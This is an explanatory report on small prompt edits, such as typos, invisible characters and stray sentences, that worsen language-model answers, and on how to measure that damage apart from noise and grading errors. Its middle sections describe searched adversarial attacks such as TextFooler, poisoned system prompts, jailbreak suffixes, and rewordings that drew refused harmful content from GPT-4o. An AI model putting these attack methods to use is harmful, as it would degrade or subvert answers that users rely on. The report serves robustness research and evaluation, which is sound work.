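# Subtle prompt perturbations that degrade the quality of language model answers

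## What is a subtle prompt perturbation, and what counts as a worse answer?

A prompt perturbation, or "edit" for short, is a small change to a language model's prompt, such as a typo, an extra space, a synonym, a reworded sentence or an irrelevant remark. People routinely make such edits without meaning anything by them. Often the answer stays as good as it was, but sometimes it gets worse even though the request is the same. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software tool with 68 kinds of edit and presents a dozen cases from multiple-choice science questions. In one, a model correctly chose wind as the option that is not a form of precipitation, but chose snow after "Which of the following" was changed to "Which off the following".

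Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, mostly written in clean prose. Users type in a hurry, so a benchmark score can overstate how well a model will answer them. Anyone who wants a system to give bad answers may prefer an edit that doesn't draw attention.

### From text to tokens to an answer

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts the text into pieces called tokens, each from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model turns each number into a list of values and calculates with those rather than with letters. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite* that most tokenisers behave like compressors, giving a common word one token and a rare word several. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used method, builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging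 the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

Tokenisers split text differently, so the same typo can produce quite different token sequences in two models. The 14 tokenisers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared have vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000. GPT-4's tokeniser splits the number 1337 into "133" and "7", while others split it into single digits.

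A small typo can change several tokens. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which is a single token but splits into "ass" and the rare token "sembly" when an extra "s" is added. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the effect across five tokeniser families. Under light noise, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7.

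Changing the tokens does not necessarily make the answer worse, though. The same visible text can be split into tokens differently, and *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) tests this change separately from typos. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, are surprisingly robust to token sequences that never occurred in training.

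From the tokens so far, the model calculates a score for every entry in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A decoding rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the calculation runs again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how even they are. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

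$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 62% chance of being chosen at temperature 2, 73% at 1 and 88% at 0.5. Its chance approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero, which is why greedy decoding is also called "temperature zero".

Under greedy decoding, a prompt edit changes the answer only if it shifts the probabilities enough to change which token is most likely at some step. Every later token then depends on the new one. Under sampling, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs, so any measurement has to separate the edit's effect from chance.

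### Which edits leave the request alone

A meaning-preserving edit changes neither what the prompt asks nor the correct answer, and removes nothing needed to find that answer. This definition follows *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a large test of models on edited benchmarks. The researchers used a language model to check the four kinds of edit they thought riskiest: typos, dropped words, merged words and split words. It flagged five of 2,400 cases where the edit had damaged something essential, such as by splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" or "to" from a statement about quantities. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched the model's 94% of the time.

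Tran instead asked a judge model whether the two texts mean the same, and got a far lower figure. Among the edits that Tran classes as natural and meaning-preserving, the model rated 67% on average as having the same meaning. The rate was 100% for changes of layout and padding, 74% for word-level edits, and low for edits that put a persona or an emotional plea before the question. The test used only six source texts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the gap makes sense, because adding "I'm really eager to know" to a question about the capital of France changes the message without changing the correct answer. The test by Romanou and colleagues is more useful for someone who wants the right answer, although it passes badly garbled text as long as a person can still decode it.

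Some edits do not count as subtle perturbations. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) includes an experiment that deletes a whole part of the prompt, such as the instruction or the worked examples. A model that does worse afterwards may lack information it needs. Tran excludes edits that insert hidden instructions, since those change the task.

What remains falls into six kinds:

- **Characters:** keyboard slips, dropped apostrophes, doubled letters, two words run together.
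- **Words:** a synonym in place of the original, or a missing "the".
- **Format and padding:** line breaks in mid-sentence, tabs for spaces, curly quotation marks for straight ones, or blank lines, spaces and quotation marks before and after the text.
- **Paraphrase:** the same request in other words, another sentence structure or a more formal register.
- **Irrelevant sentences:** the original wording stays, and something useless stands beside it.
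- **Characters a reader cannot see or tell apart:** zero-width spaces, which take up no room on the screen, or a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a".

In this report, a perturbation is subtle if it is hard to see or looks harmless. Zero-width spaces, look-alike letters and trailing blanks are hard to see, and most people would miss a doubled space. Typos, paraphrases and stray sentences are visible, but readers dismiss them as harmless. Subtlety also depends on how many changes the prompt contains. The default typo setting of Romanou and colleagues gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, and no reader would overlook that many typos in a paragraph.

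Being hard to see does not make an edit more damaging. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 small models that differ only in their tokenisers. On English questions, these models lost an average of 11% of their accuracy with look-alike letters and 53% with decorative Unicode lettering, which anyone would notice. Zero-width characters caused no average loss in Chinese but a 24% loss in Farsi. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that stray sentences can sharply raise error rates, especially on mathematical problems.

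The edits below all apply to a made-up word problem: "A lake has 12 young swans. Then 5 fly away. How many young swans are left?" The answer is 7, and none of the edits changes it. The split of "youneg" is a real example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025). The treatment of spaces and zero-width characters follows the comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues.

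| Edit | Altered text | What a reader sees | What the tokeniser produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | "12 youneg swans" | A slip, easily read as "young" | Two tokens, "you" and "neg", where "young" was one |
| Doubled space | "12␣␣young swans" (␣ marks a space) | Nothing, or a slightly wide gap | An extra token with GPT-2's tokeniser; no change with mBERT's, which collapses runs of spaces |
| Zero-width character inside "swans" | "12 young swans" | Nothing | Extra material in the middle of the word with most tokenisers; mBERT's and XGLM's normalise or remove it |
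| Irrelevant sentence | "The lake is 3 metres deep." after the first sentence | A remark of no use to the sum | The original words as before, with ordinary new tokens among them |

The stray sentence contains no odd tokens, so unusual token splits cannot fully explain the worse answers. Token count also explains little. In one of Tran's cases, doubled spaces lengthened the question from 7 tokens to 9, and in another, replacing "of" with "off" left it at 20. The answer went wrong both times.

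### Four ways to be worse

Answer quality is how well a response does what the prompt asked, measured by a stated score such as the share of correct answers, the number of software tests a program passes, or a grader's rating. Some papers call it utility. Quality can fall in four ways.

The most obvious kind of worse answer is a wrong one, such as "snow" when the correct answer is "wind". An answer can also be correct in what it says but less complete or less safe to use. A program may run but no longer check its input, or a reply about a medicine may give the dose but leave out the warning. Other answers are malformed even though the idea behind them is sound. Romanou and colleagues saw this on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. When an edit had split words in the prompt, models copied the splits into their code and produced lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which cannot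 run. Finally, an answer can be needlessly long. Three pages of working for 12 minus 5 may still reach 7, but the user has to wait for them and may pay by the token.

A multiple-choice test detects only wrong answers. Tran's cases, the benchmark of Altıntaş and colleagues, and six of the eight benchmarks that Romanou and colleagues used are multiple-choice, so most of this evidence doesn't measure missing warnings or unnecessary length.

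A different answer is not always a worse one. Tao and colleagues measure how far an edit shifts the model's next-token probabilities. A large shift does not necessarily mean a worse answer, because two equally good replies can begin with different words.

### Consistent is not the same as correct

Consistency means giving equivalent responses to prompts that ask for the same thing. Suppose two models receive the original swan problem and its four edited versions. Model A adds the numbers when it should subtract. Model B subtracts correctly, but when the problem mentions the depth of the lake, it subtracts that too.

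| Wording | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 7 |
| Typo | 17 | 7 |
| Doubled space | 17 | 7 |
| Zero-width character | 17 | 7 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 17 | 4 |
| **Same answer each time?** | Yes | No |
| **Correct** | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Model A is perfectly consistent and useless. Anyone who scored the two on consistency alone would choose it.

The opposite mistake is to look only at average accuracy, which can hide worse answers to individual questions. When Tran replaced words with others that people commonly confuse, such as "of" with "off", the answers to around fifty of the 1,172 questions changed on each model. Average accuracy hardly moved because the edit corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

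### Accidents and searches

Model B is right on 80% of the wordings above. Whether that is a good score depends on who picks the wording.

An unselected edit happens by accident or follows a fixed rule, without anyone checking the model's response first. Examples are a user's own typos and a program that doubles every tenth space. A searched edit is one that someone picks from many candidates because it harms the answer of the target model, which is the model under test or attack. Tao and colleagues make much the same distinction between their own random noise and adversarial edits, which an attacker crafts against one particular model and which behave differently on others.

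If the five wordings are equally common, Model B fails one time in five by accident, but an opponent who has found the sentence about the depth of the lake can make it fail every time. A consistent model gives equivalent answers to all wordings of a request. Searched edits exploit inconsistency, since an opponent needs only one wording that turns a good answer bad.

A model's average score over wordings can hide how badly it does on the worst one. Suppose 100 requests are each written in 100 wordings, and 98% of all the answers are correct. If two requests are too hard in every wording and the rest never fail, an opponent gains nothing by searching for a bad wording, and the model still gets 98 requests right. If instead every request fails in just two of its wordings, the average is still 98%, but an opponent who can try all 100 wordings can make the model fail on every request. Worst-case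 quality is the score when each request comes in the wording, among those tried, that the model handles worst, so it is 98% in the first case and 0% in the second. Romanou and colleagues cite an argument by Bowen Cao and others that this figure is more informative than the simple average.

Selection can also happen after the edits are made. Tran's edits follow fixed rules, so they are unselected, but the dozen printed cases were chosen because the answer went wrong. They show that such failures happen, but not how often. When someone searches for edits that worsen answers, the number of attempts also matters. Trying another wording can lower worst-case quality or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so a result for searched edits is hard to interpret without the number of wordings tried.

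## How does this differ from jailbreaks and from classic adversarial attacks?

Researchers were looking for inputs that make models fail long before chat models existed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite an early example from 2004, when researchers worked on getting spam messages classed as safe. About a decade later, researchers showed that a change too slight for anyone to notice could alter the label an image classifier gave a picture. Others then applied this idea to text classifiers by swapping words. Chat models brought two further kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Rando and colleagues define a jailbreak as a text input that bypasses a model's safeguards to produce harmful content. In a prompt injection, an adversary inserts malicious instructions into the text that a model is working from.

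| | What the attacker wants | What may change | Who is harmed | How researchers score success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial images** | A wrong label | Every pixel, by no more than a fixed amount | Whoever relies on the label | Share of pictures that get a wrong label |
| **Word substitution** | A wrong label | Some words, for others of similar meaning | Whoever relies on the label | Accuracy after the attack, and share of words changed |
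| **Jailbreaks** | Content that the model should refuse to give | Anything in the prompt | People against whom someone uses the content | A person or a judge model decides whether the output is harmful |
| **Prompt injection** | An action or disclosure that the user did not ask for | Outside text that the model reads | The user, or the owner of the data | Whether the action took place |
| **Quality-degrading edits** | A worse answer to a harmless request (nothing, if the edit is an accident) | Wording and surroundings, as long as the request and the correct answer stay the same | The person who asked | Drop in answer quality |

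A jailbreaker usually types the prompt themselves and wants a full, useful answer to a request that the developer wants the model to refuse. With a quality-degrading edit, the person typing is usually the victim, who wants a good answer to a harmless request but gets a worse one.

### From pixels to words

Digital images often store each colour value in 256 steps, so a sensible classifier should ignore any change smaller than one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that classifiers do not. They allowed every pixel value to move by at most a small amount ε, and moved each one in whichever direction made the model's error larger:

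$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label and *θ* the model's weights. *J* is the loss used in training, which is high when the model is wrong. The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub>*J* shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss, and η is the resulting change to the picture. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step in the image format, changed the label the classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph. With a much larger ε of 0.25, handwritten digits were still readable, but one simple classifier got 99.9% of them wrong.

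Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because they all push the model's output the same way. In a linear model with *n* inputs and an average weight of size *m*, changing each input by ε in the chosen direction shifts the output by ε*mn*. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and an ε of 0.007, the shift is 7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their expected effect is zero. An adversarial image is therefore a very clear example of a searched edit, since nearly all the harm comes from choosing the direction.

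A word cannot be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.007, so attacks on text classifiers replace whole words. The best known is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, tested on BERT, a 2018 language model that they trained to classify text. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. Starting with the most influential word, it gathers up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those that are the same part of speech, and drops any that push an automatic measure of sentence similarity below a threshold. If one of the remaining substitutes changes the predicted label, the attack has succeeded and stops. Otherwise TextFooler keeps the substitute that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next most influential word.

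On short film reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random positions, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. That version still searched for replacements by their effect on the classifier, so random replacements would presumably have lowered accuracy less.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used BERT itself to propose replacement words that fit the surrounding sentence. On film reviews averaging 215 words, changing 4.4% of the words, or nine to ten per review, reduced the classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%. The attack queried the classifier an average of 454 times per review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler.

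How serious these numbers are depends on whether the edited reviews still mean the same. Jin and colleagues had people label original and edited film reviews, and the labels agreed 92% of the time. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked the stricter question of whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, below the score of 4 that would mean people agreed. In one case TextFooler turned a film described as "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, which was reasonable given the new wording.

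When Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on similarity and grammar, TextFooler's success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks it analysed, from four word-substitution methods, did not preserve meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four widely used methods often produce replacements that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. Much of the reported damage therefore came from edits that would not count as meaning-preserving in this report.

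The problem is likely to recur with any edit found by search. A search keeps whatever lowers the score, and changing the meaning is an easy way to lower it, so the search will tend to find any gap in the automatic check on meaning.

### No agreed distance and no label to flip

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the classic problem as a search for the largest change in output that a permitted change in input can cause:

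$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d_{out}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

*C*(*x*) is the set of permitted versions of the input *x*, *f* is the model, and *d<sub>out</sub>* measures how far apart two outputs are. For an image classifier, both *C*(*x*) and *d<sub>out</sub>* are easy to define. *C*(*x*) contains every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most ε, and *d<sub>out</sub>* is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. Rando and colleagues give 8/255 as a typical value of ε, and note that even this well-defined problem remains largely unsolved.

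With a chat model, neither is easy to define. In the swan problem, changing "12 young swans" to "13 young swans" alters one character but changes the correct answer, while a thorough paraphrase alters nearly every character and leaves the answer at 7. A limit on the number of changed characters would therefore allow the first edit and rule out the paraphrase. Morris and colleagues point out that an indistinguishable change has no clear counterpart in text, because readers can see the difference between two texts unless it consists of invisible characters. They propose four kinds of limit: on meaning, on grammar, on the amount of text changed, and on how suspicious the result looks. Which ones apply depends on the attacker's purpose. For example, someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs good grammar, whereas someone who only needs the text to be readable can misspell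 words.

Judging the output is just as hard, since two good replies to the same prompt may share hardly any words. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) states that qualities such as helpfulness and tone have no ground truth. Researchers often use a judge model to decide, but Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that such judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

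The formula also measures how much the output changes, not how much worse it gets. Measuring a loss of quality requires replacing *d<sub>out</sub>* with the drop in score, *s*(*f*(*x*)) − *s*(*f*(*x̃*)), where *s* is the score of an answer. On multiple-choice and mathematical questions, *s* is whether the answer is right, so research on quality can be more exact than research on jailbreaks, where someone has to decide what "harmful" means. Research on quality loses this advantage when the answer is a letter or a business plan.

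Text has no agreed measure of how far an edit moves a prompt from the original, so jailbreak research dropped the limit on edits altogether. Rando and colleagues explain that this made sense because a model should never produce certain content, whatever the prompt, so any prompt that draws it out is a valid attack. That reasoning fails for answer quality, because the right answer depends on the question, and an attacker with no limit could just ask a harder one. Edits that degrade quality therefore need a limit, as adversarial images do, even without an agreed way to set it.

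### Why refusals and filters do not help

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and many also run separate filters over prompts and replies. Both defences depend on recognising harmful content. Suppose a question asks how many swans are on a lake, and an added remark about the lake's depth leads the model to answer 4 instead of 7. The question and the reply are both harmless, so a filter could catch the mistake only by working out the number of swans itself.

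In *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the bad answers that models give when a phrase is added to the prompt. Three people sorted 250 degraded answers from each of four small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters). For Llama-3.1-8B, 61% were wrong but well formed, so a user who didn't already know the answer wouldn't notice the error. For Mistral-7B, 97% rambled about something other than the task. A harmful-content filter is not designed to stop either kind, though a user would at least notice the rambling.

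The model also can't solve the problem by refusing to answer. Refusal is the desired result when someone asks for harmful content, but it is a bad answer to an ordinary question. Rando and colleagues report that some researchers consider jailbreaks an easier problem than classic adversarial attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, while a classifier has to keep getting the right label. Like the classifier, a model that resists quality-degrading edits has to keep getting things right. Rando and colleagues doubt that jailbreaks are easier, because harmful knowledge can come out in many forms, including as answers to a series of innocent questions.

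### Who could place such an edit

An attacker's options depend on their access to the target model. With white-box access, they can read its weights and internal values, including gradients like the one in the image attack. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and see the outputs. TextFooler counts as a black-box attack, but it needs the classifier's confidence scores as well as its labels. Wu and colleagues needed next-token probabilities, which they got from open models. Schwinn and colleagues also describe a "no-box" position, in which the attacker knows nothing about the model and cannot query it.

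Most users who make such an edit do it by accident, while typing. They need no special access and gain nothing. Users are the only source of edits that we can assume occur without proof, although how much these edits degrade answers is a separate question.

Many systems now fetch web pages or read files before answering, so text written by a stranger can end up in the prompt. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists site owners, contributors and adversaries among those who can embed instructions in web pages this way. They need no access to the model to publish a page, but they usually don't know which model will read it or what the user will ask. Searching for effective perturbations on a different model may not help much. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT film reviews edited to fool a simpler classifier, it still labelled 90.2% correctly.

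People already use web pages to influence models. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Google scanned an archive of public websites for known prompt-injection patterns, then used an AI model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. They found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search-engine optimisation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. Google says the archive holds 2 to 3 billion pages in each monthly snapshot but leaves out most social media. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes Google as finding a 32% relative increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor Forcepoint, a security company that ran its own study, found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

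These cases show that text on a web page can reach a model and that some site owners want AI agents to stay away, which is one possible motive for making a model work badly on a page. But they are prompt injections, which contain instructions. A doubled space or a pointless sentence matches no known injection pattern, so a scan for such patterns could not detect someone adding either one to spoil answers. It is not known whether anyone does this.

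The supplier of a prompt template, which is ready-made wording with gaps that a company fills in for each request, controls the same words in thousands of prompts. The supplier also knows which model the customer uses, so it could test many versions of the template on that model with ordinary black-box access. It might do this to sabotage a customer or to make one model look worse than another, but both motives are hypothetical. The nearest evidence is a laboratory test by Wu and colleagues, in which poisoning the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's message) lowered scores by an average of 19.1 percentage points. They discuss this method alongside prompt injection, as a way of redirecting the model, so the result is weak evidence of what harmless-looking wording could do. A supplier could also do damage by accident, since an awkward line break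 in a template appears in every prompt that uses it.

A company that wants to make a rival's product look bad could try hundreds of wordings and publish only the failures. It could also compare the two products using a prompt format that suits its own. Either method would require only black-box access and a budget for queries, and the company would stand to gain sales or reputation. This case is also hypothetical, but it takes less skill than the others because the company doesn't have to get the edit into anyone else's prompt. Readers can protect themselves by asking how many wordings the company tried and whether both products received the same ones.

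### Where the categories blur

The same text can belong to two categories. If a web page contains the sentence "Give a wrong answer", the aim is to lower quality but the method is prompt injection. Such a sentence falls outside the subject of this report, like the hidden instructions that Tran excludes. Attackers can also exploit safety measures. Wu and colleagues cite research on text that mistakenly triggers a model's guardrails, so that the model refuses an ordinary request.

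The terminology is also confusing, because the paper on CatAttack, a method that adds irrelevant phrases to mathematical problems, uses "jailbroken" for a wrong answer even though the answer is not harmful. Text optimised for jailbreaking can also degrade ordinary answers. Wu and colleagues found that jailbreaking suffixes produced with one method, GCG, lowered scores on harmless tasks by an average of 24.3 points, while those from two other methods lowered them by 1.8 points or not at all.

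Small wording changes can affect refusals as well as answers. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took about 65 harmful requests that the older models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had each refused, and reworded each one 25 times. Both models still refused more than 94% of the reworded requests. But for 28% of the original requests on GPT-4o and 32% on GPT-4.1, the model provided some or all of the harmful content in response to at least one rewording. Some rewordings asked for more or less detail, so they did not strictly preserve the original meaning, but refusals still show the same gap between average and worst case as answer quality does. A safety test that tries only one wording of each request will miss this gap.

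## How is the damage measured, and how is it told apart from noise?

Suppose a tester asks a model four questions, each in its original wording and in four edited versions, and scores each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

| | Original | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C | Edit D | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| **Question 2** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
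| **Question 3** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| **Question 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **Accuracy** | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 55% |

Whether the edits did any damage here depends on the measure.

### Five scores from one grid

The change in score is the original accuracy, *A*<sub>0</sub>, minus the accuracy after edit *j*, *A<sub>j</sub>*, in percentage points. By this measure Edit B helped and the other three did nothing. The relative performance drop divides the change by the original score:

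$$\text{relative drop}_j = \frac{A_0 - A_j}{A_0}$$

A fall in score from 80% to 70% and a fall from 40% to 30% are both 10 points, but the relative drops are 12.5% and 25%. Relative drops make weak models look more fragile, and they don't correct for guessing. Random guessing yields about 25% on a test with four options, so a fall from 40% to 30% removes two-thirds of a model's advantage over guessing.

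Edit A left the score at 50%, but only because it spoiled question 2 and repaired question 3. The flip rate counts both. If *Y<sub>ij</sub>* is the entry for question *i* in wording *j*, and wording 0 is the original, the flip rate over *n* questions is

$$F_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \left|Y_{ij} - Y_{i0}\right|$$

For Edit A it is 50%. Some researchers count changed answers instead of changed correctness, which also includes cases where one wrong answer replaces another.

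The spread between the best and worst wording is the highest accuracy minus the lowest, or 25 points in the grid. Some papers report the standard deviation of the accuracies instead, which depends less on one extreme wording. Worst-case quality gives the model credit for a question only if it is right in every wording:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \min_j Y_{ij}$$

Only question 1 passes, so *W* is 25%. No single edit pushed accuracy below 50%, so a supplier of prompt templates, who has to use one wording for every question, could not lower the score. Someone who could choose a different wording for each question could halve it. Papers on "worst-case" results do not always make clear which of these two situations they measured.

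Romanou and colleagues use a third variant for their headline drop. For each group of edits, they report the loss from the most harmful edit, so a group of six kinds of edit has more chances to produce a large loss than a group of three.

### Separating hard questions from awkward wordings

The 20 entries in the grid differ because some questions are harder than others, and because the model answers some questions correctly in one wording but not in another. Romanou and colleagues separate these two effects by splitting the variance of *Y*.

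Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the share of wordings in which the model gets question *i* right, and let a bar mean the average over questions. Because *Y* is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so its variance over the whole grid is the mean minus the mean squared. The same holds within one question, where the variance across wordings is *p<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sub>i</sub>*². Averaging that over the questions gives the prompt part. The item part is the variance of the *p<sub>i</sub>* themselves, which shows how much the questions differ in difficulty:

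$$V_{\text{prompt}} = \bar{p} - \overline{p^2} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{item}} = \overline{p^2} - \bar{p}^{\,2}$$

When the two are added, the average of *p*² cancels:

$$V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}} = \bar{p} - \bar{p}^{\,2} = \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

In the grid, the shares are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Their average is 0.55 and the average of their squares is 0.45. *V*<sub>item</sub> is therefore 0.45 − 0.3025 = 0.1475, and *V*<sub>prompt</sub> is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. The total is 0.2475, so the brittleness share, *V*<sub>prompt</sub> divided by the total, is about 40%.

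The brittleness share can be high when wording barely affects accuracy, and low when the loss is larger. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly in all ten wordings, and the other five in eight of the ten. It averages 99%, one point short of perfect, but the share is 81% because the questions hardly differ in difficulty. On a harder benchmark, the model might always get 40 questions right and 40 wrong, and answer the remaining 20 correctly in half the wordings. Awkward wording then lowers its accuracy by 10 points, from a possible 60% to 50%, but the share is only 20%.

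For this reason, Romanou and colleagues interpret the high share they found on the exam benchmarks MMLU and GPQA as a sign that models have nearly mastered the content. But guessing would also produce a high share, so the share is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. A model that guesses among four options gets each question right in about a quarter of its wordings, so nearly all the variation falls within questions.

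### Ten chances to fail

The model got question 2 wrong after Edit A, but it might also have got the original wrong on another run. Suppose that a model fails each question 5% of the time at random, whatever the wording. The chance that it gets a question right in all ten wordings is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. On a benchmark of such questions, accuracy would average 95% and worst-case quality would be about 60%. Chance alone would produce this 35-point gap, but a careless tester would attribute it to the rewording. With 100 wordings, worst-case quality would fall below 1%.

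The control is to run the unedited prompt as many times as there are wordings and score each question by its worst run. If ten runs of the original also bring the score down to 60%, the edits did nothing. Only a gap between the two scores is evidence that wording matters. A tester who finds a seemingly harmful wording can also rerun it and the original several times, since a fluke will usually disappear.

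Chance distorts comparisons of whole benchmark scores much less. With 1,000 questions of this kind, it typically moves accuracy by about 0.7 points, and the lowest of ten scores would be around one point below the average.

Random failures distort the variance split as well. Romanou and colleagues derive a version with a third part, *V*<sub>run</sub>, for the variation between repeated runs of the identical prompt:

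$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}} + V_{\text{run}}$$

Measuring *V*<sub>run</sub> takes several runs of each prompt, but the study ran each prompt only once. Its prompt part therefore includes any random variation, which is why the paper calls it an upper limit. For the model that fails 5% of the time at random, running ten wordings once each would give a brittleness share of about 90%, although the true share is zero.

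The choice of questions also adds uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which a tester can measure by running the same questions again, from data noise, which arises because a benchmark contains only some of the possible questions. Comparing the original and edited versions of the same questions removes much of the data noise, because a hard question is hard in both versions. Suppose 50 of 1,172 questions switch between right and wrong, roughly as in Tran's test of commonly confused words. The standard error of the net change is then √50 / 1,172, or 0.6 points. If the tester had used a different set of 1,172 questions for each version, with accuracy around 80%, the standard error would be about 1.7 points.

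### Noise at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, though in theory it should always give the same one. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. For example, a computer's results for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) ordinarily differ in the last digit. Online services process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference that small can change which one the model picks.

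In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how often judge models, which are language models that grade other models' answers, give the same verdict when they receive the same prompt twice. They tested 25 judges, all but one at temperature zero. Across 98 combinations of judge and task, the share of verdicts that stayed the same ranged from 63% to 100%, and it was 99% or higher in only a third of the combinations.

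In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, ten times for each of 29 tasks. The flip rate here is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the most common one. At temperature zero it averaged 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and it reached 50% on one task. Yagubyan thinks the cause is probably how the service does its calculations. But the main experiment showed the two answers in random order, and if the temperature-zero runs did the same, some of the flips may come from the order. Bellibatlu and colleagues ruled this out by using identical prompts, so their evidence is better. Either way, if a test sends each prompt only once, researchers cannot tell whether the edit caused a changed answer, even at temperature zero.

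### When the marking is at fault

Sometimes the model's answer is correct but the scoring program marks it wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such errors account for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier research.

The study tested four small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice science tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the much harder GPQA Diamond). The others asked for free-form answers about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics (MATH) and short facts (SimpleQA). The study used 12 prompt templates for each benchmark, which differed in features such as the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format. The questions stayed the same, and decoding was greedy.

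Hua and colleagues then scored the answers in two ways. The first used each benchmark's standard fixed rule, except on SimpleQA, which has none. On multiple-choice questions, this rule picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without using a written reply. On NarrativeQA, it counts the words that the reply shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference is "50 years". The second method gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the reference answer and the reply, and had it judge whether the reply matched the reference answer.

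With the fixed rule, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge model, the deviation was 0.005. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so on the worst template the rule was probably failing to detect the model's choice. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judge's scores, which must be a mistake, because 12 scores with that range would have a deviation of at least 0.03.)

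The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent across templates. Average agreement between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, on a scale where 1 means that two templates rank the models identically. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge made little difference to most models' results. The older Llama-2-7B-Chat showed the same pattern, with its deviation falling from 0.14 to 0.02, so recent improvements in models can't be the explanation. On MATH, where the rule-based marking program simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, the ranking was as stable with the program as with a judge.

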